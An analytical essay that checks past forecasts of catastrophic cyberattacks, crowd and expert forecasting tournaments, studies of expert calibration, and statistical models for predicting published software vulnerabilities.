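Some forecasters have predicted a cyber attack that kills many people or cripples a whole country. American officials often call this a "cyber Pearl Harbor", after Japan's surprise attack in 1941. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces the comparison through 25 years of US debate and finds that the attack was "always supposedly just around the corner". The comparison first appeared in 1991, according to C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), which calls such doom scenarios "a dangerous distraction".

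Leon Panetta, who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor as US defense secretary in 2012, now fears an AI attack equal to "several nuclear bombs" (Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026)). In the same article Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, says an attack on an unprecedented scale is "assured", in perhaps one year or perhaps five. Neither gives a firm deadline, so a year without such an attack can't prove either of them wrong. A few forecasters did give a date.

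### The dated forecasts

In December 2002 the research firm IDC polled its about 700 analysts and published ten predictions. ITBusiness.ca quoted John Gantz, IDC's head of research, as saying, "There will be a major cyber-terrorism event in 2003." He expected it to disrupt the economy and cripple the internet for "a day or two". He also expected the looming war with Iraq to provoke the attackers, who would copy an attack made that October on the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find websites. The October attack had only slowed the internet down.

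The Guardian's *Electronic Pearl Harbor* (2003) quotes a security company executive who told Congress that "people will die". But in *Assessing the Risks of Cyber Terrorism, Cyber War and Other Cyber Threats*, Lewis (2002) questioned how likely catastrophic cyber attacks were.

The Iraq war began in March 2003, but no cyberterror attack of that kind followed. The closest event was the Slammer worm that January, which infected 75,000 machines and reached 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to USENIX, a computing association. It knocked out thousands of cash machines, but the worst was over within hours and nobody has tied it to terrorists. Gantz said IDC usually got seven out of ten predictions right, as Frauenheim (2002) reported in *IDC*. If we take 70% as IDC's probability for this prediction, its Brier score is 0.49. A 5% forecast would have scored 0.0025.

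In late 2004, the Pew Research Center asked internet experts whether "at least one devastating attack" would occur within ten years on "the networked information infrastructure or the country's power grid". Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) report in *The Future of the Internet* that 66% agreed, 11% disagreed, 7% challenged the question and 16% skipped it. For *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), Pew asked experts whether, by 2025, a major cyber attack would have done "widespread harm" to a country's security and to its ability to protect itself and its population. This time Pew defined the harm as "significant loss of life", or property losses, damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars".

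Gartner (July 2021) predicted that by 2025 attackers would have "weaponized" operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment, "to successfully harm or kill humans". It also predicted that fatal attacks on systems with physical effects would cost over $50 billion by 2023. It gave no probability for either forecast and cited no survey.

For its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023* (2023), the World Economic Forum asked business and security leaders how likely it was that geopolitical instability would lead to "a far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event in the next two years".

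| Forecast | Respondents | Share agreeing | Nearest event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC: major cyberterror event in 2003 | Over 700 analysts, for the whole list | Not given | Slammer, 2003 | False |
| Pew, 2004: devastating attack within ten years | 1,286 | 66% | No clear candidate | False, unless ordinary worms count |
| Pew, 2014: widespread harm by 2025 | 1,642 | 61% | NotPetya, 2017 | Probably false |
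| Gartner: attackers harm or kill people through industrial systems by 2025 | No survey | Not given | Heating failure in Lviv, 2024 | Harm arguable, killing unproven |
| Gartner: fatal attacks cost over $50 billion by 2023 | No survey | Not given | None | False |
| World Economic Forum: catastrophic event within two years | 117 | 93% of security leaders and 86% of business leaders chose "moderately" or "very" likely | Attack on Kyivstar, 2023 | Probably false |

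### Where the verdict turns on a word

Pew's respondents noticed in 2004 that "devastating" was unclear. Simson Garfinkel, a computer security writer, replied that there was already a devastating attack every six to twelve months, and asked whether Pew meant one with loss of life. Fred Hapgood, a science writer, said no such attack would happen if the word meant something like a day without the internet. The forecast therefore came true almost immediately if the attacks Garfinkel described count, but it never came true by Hapgood's definition. The question also wasn't limited to cyber attacks, so it could include the 2013 attack in which gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a Californian substation, although the utility avoided a blackout. The first confirmed blackout caused by hackers was in Ukraine, not the United States, and came in December 2015, a year after the forecast period ended.

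The 2014 definition was much better, but several real attacks are still hard to classify under it. The table applies that definition and Gartner's July 2021 wording to five of them.

| Attack | Harm | "Widespread harm" for Pew? | Harm through industrial systems for Gartner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion in damage | Almost | Before the forecast |
| University Hospital Düsseldorf, 2020 | A patient died after her ambulance was sent elsewhere | No | Before the forecast |
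| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Days of fuel shortages in the eastern United States | No | Before the forecast |
| Heating company in Lviv, 2024 | Over 600 buildings lost heating for about two days in winter | No | Yes, if cold homes count as harm |
| Synnovis, London, 2024 | A delayed blood test contributed to a death | No | Only on a loose reading |

NotPetya comes closest to Pew's threshold but falls short, because "tens of billions" normally means at least $20 billion. Much of the loss also fell on multinational companies, so it is doubtful that the attack harmed any one nation's capacity to defend itself, which the question also required. Someone who reads the threshold generously could still call the forecast true.

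At one company, NotPetya did come close to another outcome that experts had dismissed. The National Academies' *Information Technology for Counterterrorism* (2003) judged it "highly unlikely" that an attacker could destroy all of an economy's important data and every backup at once. NotPetya wiped all but one of the servers that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network. Maersk recovered partly through luck, because a power cut in Ghana had taken the remaining server offline. The 2003 judgement was about a whole economy, so it still stands.

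With hospital attacks, it is hard to say how many deaths are "significant" and which deaths the attacks caused. German prosecutors concluded that the patient in Düsseldorf would probably have died anyway. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on US hospitals had killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. Many people would call that a significant loss of life, but the deaths were spread over many attacks, and Pew asked about "a major cyber attack". Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist who answered Pew in 2014, had predicted a similar pattern for financial damage, with billions in losses building up so slowly that everyone accepted them as a cost of doing business.

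In December 2021, Gartner made its July forecast easier to fulfil by replacing "operational technology environments" with "a critical infrastructure cyber-physical system". Gartner (2020) had defined cyber-physical systems broadly enough to include clinical healthcare, so the attack on Synnovis, which tests blood for London hospitals, fits the December wording far better than the July wording. But "weaponized" suggests that the attackers meant to hurt people, and the gang that attacked Synnovis wanted a ransom. The Lviv attack is the strongest support for the original forecast because the attackers tampered with industrial controls, though I would want evidence of injuries before calling the forecast correct.

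TechTarget's *Gartner* cites the Colonial Pipeline attack and the reported remote tampering with a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, as incidents behind that forecast. The Oldsmar incident may not have been an attack. In 2023 the city's former manager said that an employee had probably caused it by mistake.

The World Economic Forum asked about an "event", which could be an accident as well as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world. The outage was far-reaching, but geopolitical instability did not cause it. Geopolitical instability did lead to the December 2023 attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. The attack cut off about 24 million customers, some of them for days, which was a disaster for the company but hardly a catastrophe on the scale the question implied.

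### What the percentages mean

In Pew's 2014 survey, 61% of respondents said yes, which doesn't mean that they put the chance at 61%. If everyone who said yes had put the chance at 55% and everyone who said no had put it at 10%, the average would be 37%. If the event didn't happen, a 37% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.14, while a 61% forecast would get 0.37. Pew didn't collect probabilities, so nobody can calculate its experts' actual score.

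Some votes don't match the voters' explanations. Dave Kissoondoyal, a chief executive, voted yes but wrote that he "would not say" a major attack would have caused widespread harm. Tim Bray, a software developer, voted no but expected devastating attacks on companies and "perhaps whole economies". The respondents also chose to take part. Pew invited about 12,000 people, according to Splinter's *5 ways cyber attacks ensure our inevitable doom*, so only about one in seven answered.

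Successive accounts of the World Economic Forum's result stated it more strongly. Fewer than half of either group had chosen "very likely", and the headline figures of 93% and 86% include those who chose "moderately likely". The World Economic Forum's press release, *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of 'Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years'* (2023), shortened this to "likely" and called the event a cyberattack. iTnews' *A catastrophic global cyber attack could happen in the next two years* reported that the same leaders believed a global attack was "imminent".

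### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a much better test of these forecasts than an ordinary year, because a country with skilled hackers had every reason to use them. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, many experts predicted a sweeping, coordinated cyber offensive that would play a decisive role. Three days before the invasion, *Why Critical Infrastructure Attacks Are Everyone's Problem* (Gosaduff, 2022) repeated Gartner's forecast of deaths from cyber attacks and discussed Russian attacks on Ukrainian government websites.

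The expected cyber offensive began about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022, when attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network by overwriting their memory. Customers in Ukraine and across Europe lost their connections, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. A senior Ukrainian official first described a huge loss of communications, but said months later that the army had used the satellite link mainly as a backup.

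Other attackers wiped data from government and company computers. In April defenders stopped malware designed to cut the power, but in October hackers caused a blackout during a wave of missile strikes that did far more damage to the grid. The experts correctly predicted that Russia would use cyber attacks but overestimated how much they would matter. CNAS concludes that the attacks played "a relatively modest role". Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk had predicted this two weeks before the invasion, arguing in *War on the Rocks* that there would be no cyber "shock and awe".

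### Why cyber operations have fallen short

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) offers a general explanation. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon assistant secretary for cyber policy, argues that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic, meaning able to produce broad and lasting effects on a country, but attackers have almost always used them for tactical purposes. He gives three reasons.

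One obstacle to using cyber weapons in war is that attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do. The attackers who hit Viasat probably didn't intend to disconnect German wind turbines, and NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies in Russia. Generals can't plan a campaign around weapons this unpredictable. Secrecy is another obstacle, since the officers planning a war may not be cleared to know which cyber tools exist. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) likewise lists heavy classification and difficult command and control among the traits of cyber conflict.

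Sulmeyer considers the shortage of experts the most important limit. CNAS likewise argues, in writing about Ukraine, that even a large state can prepare only a few sophisticated attacks at a time, because each takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work.

He expects AI agents to ease this shortage more than the other two problems, and therefore to "significantly expand the strategic potential of cyber operations". There is some evidence that AI can ease the shortage. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available by April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, however, AI help gave people no statistically significant advantage on hacking tasks. Just Security describes how an attacker could use autonomous agents to attack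 targets across a whole sector in parallel.

The historical rate of catastrophic cyber attacks could understate future risk if AI lets states mount more campaigns. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack had been above about 8% since 1991, there would have been a better than 95% chance of at least one by now. Counting NotPetya as the only one gives a rate of about 3% a year. If states mounted ten ambitious campaigns a year, each with an independent 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk would also be about 3%. If AI let them mount a hundred with the same chance each, the risk would be 26%. These campaign figures are invented, and better defences could lower the chance per campaign. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

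The lack of catastrophic attacks may also have a different explanation. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist, told Pew in 2014 that the states able to launch such an attack had no motive, while terrorists who might have the motive lacked the skills. If Clark was right, giving a state more experts changes little, and the greater danger is that AI gives the skills to people who already want to cause a disaster. Clark added that terrorists had easier ways to do this sort of damage, and AI may not change that.

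Sulmeyer forecasts capabilities without giving a date or a probability. The argument is a good reason to distrust a base rate from before 2026, but it doesn't provide a new one.

### Prevention or false alarm

Forecasters can argue that disaster didn't happen because people heeded their warnings. Some evidence suggests they did. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 74% of leaders said geopolitical instability had moderately or substantially influenced their security strategy, though this doesn't show that the changes prevented a catastrophe. The argument fails for IDC's forecast, because the owners of 75,000 machines hadn't installed a fix for the flaw that Slammer exploited, even though it had been available for months.

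A forecast can defeat itself in this way, but a quiet period can also mean that attackers held back or that the danger was never as great as forecasters thought. Each explanation should leave different traces:

| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Defences worked | Serious attempts that failed because of a particular defence, while similar targets without it suffered |
| Attackers held back | Intruders who had the access they needed and didn't use it |
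| The danger was exaggerated | Few serious attempts, and little harm even to badly defended targets |

The attempted attack on Ukraine's power grid in April 2022 is a good example of prevention, because investigators recovered the malware and could see what it was meant to do. In the United States, attackers seem instead to be holding back. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have broken into American infrastructure, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told Axios that states know the risks of attacking the country directly.

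The prevention argument also becomes harder to believe as the number of supposed near misses grows. If defences have a 90% chance of stopping each catastrophic attack, they have a 59% chance of stopping five in a row and a 12% chance of stopping 20. Someone who credits the warnings with preventing dozens of catastrophes must believe that the defences were almost perfect, which doesn't fit the record of ordinary break-ins. Governments may keep some near misses secret, so a lack of public examples is only moderate evidence that the warnings were false alarms.

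Forecasters could make it easier to tell whether a warning was exaggerated or a defence worked by giving two probabilities, one for targets that adopt the defence and one for those that don't. A forecast might put the yearly chance of a week-long shutdown at 10% for hospitals without offline backups and 3% for hospitals with them. If few hospitals in either group shut down, the warning was exaggerated. If the unprotected hospitals shut down about as often as predicted and the others rarely do, the backups probably prevented shutdowns, provided the two groups were otherwise similar.

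## Testing the calibration of experts and crowds

Unlike Pew's surveys, the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament, which opened in March 2022, asked for probabilities and scored their accuracy. *Come Compete in the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Challenge* (Brooks and Rosenzweig, 2022) invited every reader of the national security website Lawfare to take part. According to Metaculus' *White Hat Cyber* (2022), the prizes totalled $2,500, and the platform hid the crowd's forecast at first, which kept early forecasters from copying it. About 35% of the early participants were new to Metaculus. The organisers didn't recruit a separate group of security experts, so the results come from a mixed crowd of hobbyists and professionals.

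Of the 43 questions, 37 received an answer. Six of those asked for a number or a date, and the other 31 were yes/no questions. Thirty of the yes/no questions resolved to "no". The one that resolved to "yes" asked whether the United States would claim that a Russian disinformation campaign had tried to influence the 2022 midterm elections.

### The yes/no questions

Brooks and colleagues report an average log score of 0.43 for the community forecast, the median of the participants' forecasts. A second version, which gives more weight to people with good track records, scored 0.64. Across all yes/no questions on Metaculus, the two versions averaged 0.29 and 0.33, so the tournament's forecasts look about 50% and 90% better than usual, respectively.

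Someone who knew nothing about security and said 10% every time would have beaten both. Each "no" scores 1 + log₂ 0.9, or 0.848, and the single "yes" scores −2.322, so the average is (30 × 0.848 − 2.322) / 31, or about 0.75.

| Forecast | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | 0.75 |
| Metaculus, weighted by past record | 0.64 |
| 20% every time | 0.61 |
| 30% every time | 0.45 |
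| Metaculus community | 0.43 |
| One in three every time | 0.38 |
| 50% every time | 0 |

The community did about as well as someone who forecast 30% for every question. It was on the right side of 50% for 28 of the 31 questions, but answering "no" every time would have been right for 30.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the two Metaculus averages include a 32nd question, a numerical one whose answer fell outside the allowed range. A score of about −2.6 on that question would explain the weighted forecast's entire shortfall against the 10% rule. Explaining the community's shortfall would take a score of about −9, which a forecaster gets for giving the true answer a one-in-a-thousand chance.

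The 10% rule also benefits from hindsight, because nobody knew in March 2022 that 30 questions would resolve to "no". If five had resolved to "yes", the same rule would have scored only 0.34. A newcomer who guessed that a third of the events would happen would have done worse than the crowd. The questions also weren't independent. Several concerned Russia, and if the war in Ukraine had spread to other countries that spring, several answers could have changed together.

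Forecasters still had reasons to start with low probabilities. Many questions were about rare, dramatic events happening within ten months, and some of these events had happened only once before. For instance, the FBI had obtained a warrant in 2021 to remove hackers' tools from private computers, and one question was whether it would become public that the FBI had sought another in 2022. No such request became public. The tournament seems to provide no evidence that the crowd could beat a sensible base rate, and weak evidence that it couldn't.

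The comparison with the rest of Metaculus is even less informative about skill. On a set of questions split evenly between "yes" and "no", no constant forecast can score above 0, so a forecaster would have to distinguish likely from unlikely events to score 0.33. Here a constant forecast could reach 0.79. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on how hard the questions were.

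### Early and final forecasts

A crowd's final forecast on a question with a deadline is often a poor test of its foresight, because by then most of the period has passed and forecasters can see that nothing has happened. Someone planning a budget needs the forecast from the start of the year. Metaculus also scores the crowd over a question's whole lifetime, which gives a rough idea of what the crowd thought earlier.

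Metaculus' *Will a DDoS attack of greater than 3.5TPS occur in 2022?* (2022) asked about a flood of traffic above 3.5 terabits per second. The crowd's final forecast was a respectable 10%, but its lifetime score was −31.6, on a scale that multiplies the log score by 100. Someone who had said 60% from March to December would have scored the same (solving 1 + log₂(1 − p) = −0.316 for p).

The same calculation works for seven more questions, and all eight resolved to "no". The crowd ended up very confident about *Will any single cyberattack in 2022 result in damages over $10 billion?* (2022), *Will China make a successful, major cyberattack on Taiwanese critical infrastructure* (2022) and *Will the US executive branch attempt to ban or otherwise further limit* ransom payments. It was less sure about *Will a cyberattack directly cause one or more deaths in 2022?* and *Will there be a successful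 cyberattack on the 2022 FIFA World Cup?*, and least sure about *Will a popular online identity verification service be breached in 2022?* and *Will an impactful penetration of a software supply chain be discovered* (2022).

| Event | Steady forecast with the same lifetime score | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Record traffic flood | 60% | 10% |
| Supply-chain break-in discovered by an outsider | 50% | 41% |
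| Breach of an identity verification service | 48% | 36% |
| US limits on ransom payments | 43% | 1% |
| Death directly caused by a cyberattack | 36% | 16% |
| Attack on the World Cup | 23% | 26% |
| Major Chinese attack on Taiwan's infrastructure | 21% | 1% |
| Single attack costing over $10 billion | 19% | 1% |

If the final forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the events independent, there was a 20% chance that none of the eight would happen, so that outcome is unremarkable. For the steady forecasts the chance was only 2%, which suggests that the crowd overestimated the likelihood of such events for most of the year. However, these eight aren't a random sample of the 31 questions, and they don't include the one that resolved to "yes".

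The final forecasts for the supply-chain and identity questions are oddly high, given that almost no time was left. The forecasters may have been unsure how Metaculus would interpret words like "impactful" and "popular". A probability can include doubt about how a question will be resolved as well as about the events themselves, and a reader who sees only "41%" can't tell how much comes from each.

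The choice of threshold mattered too. When Brooks and Rosenzweig announced the tournament, their draft of the traffic question set the threshold at 2.4 terabits per second, and the final version raised it to 3.5. Another attack as large as the one Google absorbed in 2017 would have passed the draft threshold but not the final one.

By Metaculus' own comparison, the crowd's combined forecast scored better than its average member's on all eight questions, though a crowd can do this and still forecast poorly.

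### Numbers

The tournament's worst results came on questions about quantities. On the five that Metaculus could score in the usual way, the community averaged 0.70 and the weighted forecast 0.75, against 1.44 for numerical questions across the platform. A perfect numerical forecast can score around 6, so these figures can't be compared with the yes/no scores. Five questions are too few to conclude much from, but two of the misses are instructive.

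Metaculus' *How many ransomware attacks against U.S. educational institutions will be reported* (2022) drew 44 forecasters. Their median forecast was 1,287, and they gave a 50% chance that the number would fall between 1,131 and 1,441. The reported number was 1,981, 54% above the median. The forecasters had given a 2.5% chance to anything over 2,000.

That total matches Emsisoft's figure for the year, which counted schools in the affected districts, not separate attacks. About 1,300 of the schools belonged to the Los Angeles district, which was hit by a single attack in September. The forecasters had until 31 December to raise their estimates, but the median never reached the total. Some had probably stopped paying attention. The larger mistake was to treat the total as the sum of many small events, when an attack on one very large district could add more than a thousand schools at once.

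The second miss was on a Metaculus question about what percentage of ransomware victims whose data was encrypted would report paying a ransom. The crowd's median forecast was 27.6%, and it gave a 50% chance that the figure would fall between 21.5% and 33.2%. The actual figure was 46%. The crowd scored below zero on both questions, so it would have done better to treat every value in the permitted range as equally likely.

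The crowd did well on a slower-moving figure. On the Metaculus question *What will the estimated cybersecurity workforce gap for the United States be*, the crowd's median forecast was 392,000 unfilled jobs. The answer was 411,000, within the range the crowd had given a 50% chance.

The crowd tended to expect too many spectacular events, and on these two questions it underestimated ordinary crime. Anyone who relied on its forecasts in 2022 might have worried too much about a record-breaking attack and not enough about ransomware in schools.

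Brooks and colleagues report that 18% of the questions never received an answer, compared with 8% of other Metaculus questions, although six out of 43 is 14%. A 2022 Metaculus question about what percent of global organizations would experience at least 10 successful email-based phishing attacks attracted 57 forecasters, more than the question about schools, but never received an answer.

### Other crowds

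RAND, a research organisation, ran a longer-lived forecasting crowd that has since closed. Its archive has 298 scored questions on geopolitics, technology and policy. They include *Will the Center for Strategic and International Studies record a “significant cyber incident”* (2023), about incidents involving quantum computing; *How many global victims of data-leaking ransomware will there be* (2025), about victims in August 2025; and *In the next 18 months, will a Russian government cyber attack occur* (2024), about attacks with physical effects on energy or transport in a NATO country.

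Good Judgment Open asked two similar questions. The first was whether a NATO member would accuse Russia of a cyberattack that had killed at least five people within the member's borders (*Between 4 March 2022 and 4 September 2022, will a NATO member*, 2022). The second was whether the US would publicly accuse Iran of a destructive cyberattack on American critical infrastructure (*Will the US publicly accuse Iran of committing an act of cyberwar*, 2025).

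| Event | Platform | Final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant incident involving quantum computing, 2023 | RAND | 0% | No |
| 450 to 549 victims of data-leaking ransomware, August 2025 | RAND | 82% | Yes |
| Russian cyber attack with physical effects in a NATO country | RAND | 4% | Awaiting a ruling |
| NATO member accuses Russia of a lethal cyberattack, 2022 | Good Judgment Open | 4% | No |
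| US accuses Iran of cyberwar, 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 11% | No |

A fourth RAND question, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), closed at 4% and resolved to "no".

There were too few questions to show how well either crowd understood cyber threats, even though the record looks excellent. All the questions that resolved to "no" were about extreme events, so a person who said 5% to each of them would also have an excellent record on those questions. RAND's archive shows the crowd's earlier forecasts only as curves on a chart, so its tables contain only final forecasts.

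The ransomware question closed on 1 September, when August was already over and anyone who followed the gangs' websites could estimate the total, so the 82% was closer to an estimate of something that had already happened than to a forecast. The correct range was also the obvious one from the beginning. August's count had been 398 in 2023 and 449 in 2024, and another rise of 51 would give 500, in the middle of that range.

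The Russian question is the most interesting because the low forecast may prove wrong. The crowd was at 7% on 1 October 2025 and 6% in early December, according to RAND's *Forecasted Questions*, and ended the year at 4%. On 29 December, attackers whom Polish officials linked to Russia damaged control equipment at wind and solar farms in Poland, although the power stayed on. RAND's rules list "damage to equipment" as an example of a physical effect. If this attack counts, the final forecast gets a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible. The question's wording also makes grading harder, because each forecast covered the 18 months after its date, so one from October 2025 runs until April 2027.

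Security practitioners have also organised small panels of their own. *Previous Forecasts* lists 12 scored forecasts by panels that the blogger magoo assembled. Their average score is 0.289, but this is of little use because the list seems to mix two versions of the Brier scale. The average would be worse than always saying 50% on the usual scale, where that scores 0.25, but better on Brier's original scale, where it scores 0.5. A 1.64% forecast about a flaw in the Chromium browser has a score of 0.0003, which is its square, as on the usual scale. A 5.6% forecast about Firefox has a score of 0.006, which is twice its square, as on the original scale.

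The individual forecasts are more informative. The panels did very well when they gave low probabilities to attackers exploiting critical browser flaws within a given month. Their worst score, 0.86, came from expecting a worm to spread through the Log4j flaw within 90 days, when no such worm appeared. That score implies a forecast of about 66% if it was calculated on the original scale, or 93% on the usual one. Although the panelists knew the subject well, their worst mistake was the same kind that the tournament's crowd made.

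They did better with a range. In January 2022, 17 panelists gave a 90% chance that Project Zero, a Google research team, would list between 29 and 74 zero-days exploited that year. *Forecasting in-the-wild 0days* (magoo, 2022) reports that the count was 36, down from 57. After their first estimates, the panelists discussed how the count could change even if attacks did not, for example because Apple and Android had only recently begun disclosing exploited flaws. They could revise their estimates as they went, and their final range was wide enough to allow for such a shift.

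### What identifies a good expert

Organisations that can't test an expert's forecasts usually judge the expert by experience, confidence or agreement with colleagues. Swedish researchers examined whether these are good substitutes for testing.

In a 2010 exercise called Baltic Cyber Shield, 16 attackers tried to break into networks that six teams were defending. Beforehand, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues asked participants how likely an attacker was to succeed in running code on a defended machine, and they reported the answers in *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*. Fifteen people gave estimates for eight scenarios. The average estimates ranged from 43%, for an outsider with a moderately serious flaw to exploit, to 86%, for an attacker who already had a user's access and a serious flaw to exploit.

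The averages don't show how much the experts disagreed. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) ranged from 8 percentage points in the scenario that divided them least to 30 in the one that divided them most. Yet the experts were almost equally confident in both, rating their confidence at 3.5 out of 5 in the first and 3.3 in the second.

One variable in the estimates was non-executable memory, a defence that stops a computer from running code in areas meant for data. Oddly, in three of the four comparisons, the experts on average thought the attack slightly more likely to succeed with the defence on than off (86% against 81% in one case). The differences were not statistically significant, but they show that a precise-looking average can contain a good deal of noise.

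Holm and his coauthors took the respondents' overall agreement as a sign that they were real experts, and said they hoped to find out how close the estimates were to the truth. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* tested this by comparing the estimates with attacks observed during the exercise. The experts' advice was "fairly inaccurate" at this level of generality. A model built from their answers was probably better when it gave more weight to those with more expertise.

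A larger study makes it doubtful that one can find those people by looking at their careers. Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, used four surveys on different areas of cyber security, with 271 participants in total. They compared calibration with three possible signs of it:

| Possible sign of a well-calibrated expert | Relation to calibration |
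|---|---|
| Agreement with other experts | Average correlation of 0.407 |
| Experience | No significant correlation |
| Self-rated knowledge | No significant correlation |

People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable tended to have more experience, so their self-ratings had some basis. But that experience didn't make their estimates noticeably better calibrated.

A correlation of 0.407 is useful but modest, because it means agreement accounts for about a sixth of the variation in calibration (0.407² ≈ 0.17). Agreement can also mislead when everyone relies on the same information. The tournament's forecasters agreed fairly closely about attacks on schools, and most of them were wrong. An expert who disagrees with the rest deserves some extra scrutiny, but the other experts could all be missing the same thing.

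A better option is to test people directly. In Cooke's classical method, experts answer some questions whose answers the researcher knows, and those who do well get more weight on the questions whose answers are unknown. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) applied this method to 24 attack scenarios in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*. The weighted estimates of success rates for attacks on servers ranged from 15% to 67%.

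Five years later, Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, tried 1,223 attacks on servers using ready-made tools. Eight worked, or 0.7%, and all eight used the same tool. They didn't adapt the tools to their targets as a skilled attacker would, so the result doesn't refute the estimates. But it shows how much the probability of "success" depends on who is attacking. A forecast that doesn't specify the attacker could be reasonable for a professional but more than twenty times too high for a novice.

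Vendors' annual predictions rest on the idea that security professionals forecast better than other people. Chenette tested part of that idea in his master's thesis, *An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants When Asked To Forecast*. He ran 20 surveys about security events and compared the answers of security professionals with those of other IT staff. He could not support the claim that the professionals' judgments were distinct.

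The thesis tested whether the two groups' forecasts differed, not which group was more accurate. But if their forecasts look alike, the professionals can't be much more accurate as a group. Both groups worked in IT, so the result doesn't show how well people with no technical background would forecast. Practice at forecasting may matter more than job title. Brooks and colleagues found some indication that experienced Metaculus users did better than newcomers, though they give no figures.

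### Military technology

Experts did much better in one study. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about the technology of 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army technologists graded the predictions from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.94, while those about weapons fired at visible targets averaged 0.50.

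These are capability forecasts, and the standard for grading them was generous. A prediction counted as true if anyone in the world had demonstrated a complete working system, put one on sale or begun using one experimentally. The system didn't have to be used in a war or change the outcome of one. The study dropped predictions that were too vague to grade, and doing the same to many vendors' lists would have removed a large part of them. The study also didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, an omission that Kott and Perconti themselves call profound.

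The grading was strict in one respect. Many of the original statements were conditional, such as that a technology would be possible if research went well, but the study graded them as predictions that the technology would exist. The graders also worked about two years before the 2020 deadline, so a few technologies arriving in that time could have raised the score.

Computing may be easier to forecast than heavy weapons. Kott and Perconti cite Albright's review of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to computing power already growing steadily and getting cheaper, which gave forecasters a reliable trend to extend.

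The high scores depend heavily on how the grader treats dates. Kott and Perconti also cite a study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. To succeed in that study, a forecast's timing had to be off by no more than 30% of the number of years it looked ahead, so a forecast for 25 years ahead could be at most seven and a half years early or late. In the military study, a technology predicted for 2020 passed even if it had arrived in 2001. The 14% is therefore more relevant to deciding which year to pay for a defence, though the 0.76 offers some reassurance about forecasts of whether an attack will ever be possible.

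## Statistical forecasts of vulnerabilities, exploitation and incidents

The White Hat crowd did worst at forecasting quantities, but some quantities in cyber security are regular enough for a simple model to predict. These quantities are based on thousands of similar events with public dates, so anyone can check a forecast when its period ends. Such models now forecast how many software flaws will be published in a year, which flaws attackers will exploit, and how likely an organisation is to suffer an incident.

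### Counting flaws before they appear

Most publicly known software flaws have an entry in a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry has an identifier, such as CVE-2020-0100, made up of a year and a serial number. Software makers and other authorised organisations often reserve an identifier long before they publish the entry.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) used this delay to predict upcoming publications. Once CVE-2020-0100 has been published, the 99 lower numbers presumably exist too, even if many are still unpublished. The standard formula for numbered objects estimates the total as m + m/k − 1, where m is the highest number seen and k is how many have been seen. If eight entries have been seen and the highest number is 40, the estimate is 40 + 5 − 1 = 44.

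Past delays then suggest when each entry will come out. In the paper's example, 940 of 1,000 past flaws came out in the year on their identifier, 54 a year later, three after two years and two after three years. A new entry therefore has a 94% chance of coming out in the year on its identifier. If it doesn't, its chance of coming out the next year is 92%, because 54 of the 59 late flaws did so. Adding up every entry's chance of coming out in a given year gives the forecast for that year.

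Another of their methods treats the list as a queue:

Entries published = (entries already waiting + new arrivals) × share that get through within the period

If 3,000 entries are waiting, 9,000 more will arrive and 80% of the total will get through the queue, the forecast is 9,600. The median wait was 51 days, but the mean was 162 because a few entries had waited up to 17 years. The method ignores entries that have been in the queue too long.

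To test these methods, Leverett and his coauthors made forecasts for periods that had already ended, training their models only on earlier data. The average error was 12% for forecasts one month ahead, 8% for three months, 7% for six months and 3% for a year. A year is easier to forecast than a month because daily swings in the number of published vulnerabilities cancel out over the longer period. On some days nobody publishes any, and on one day in 2020 the list grew by 243 entries.

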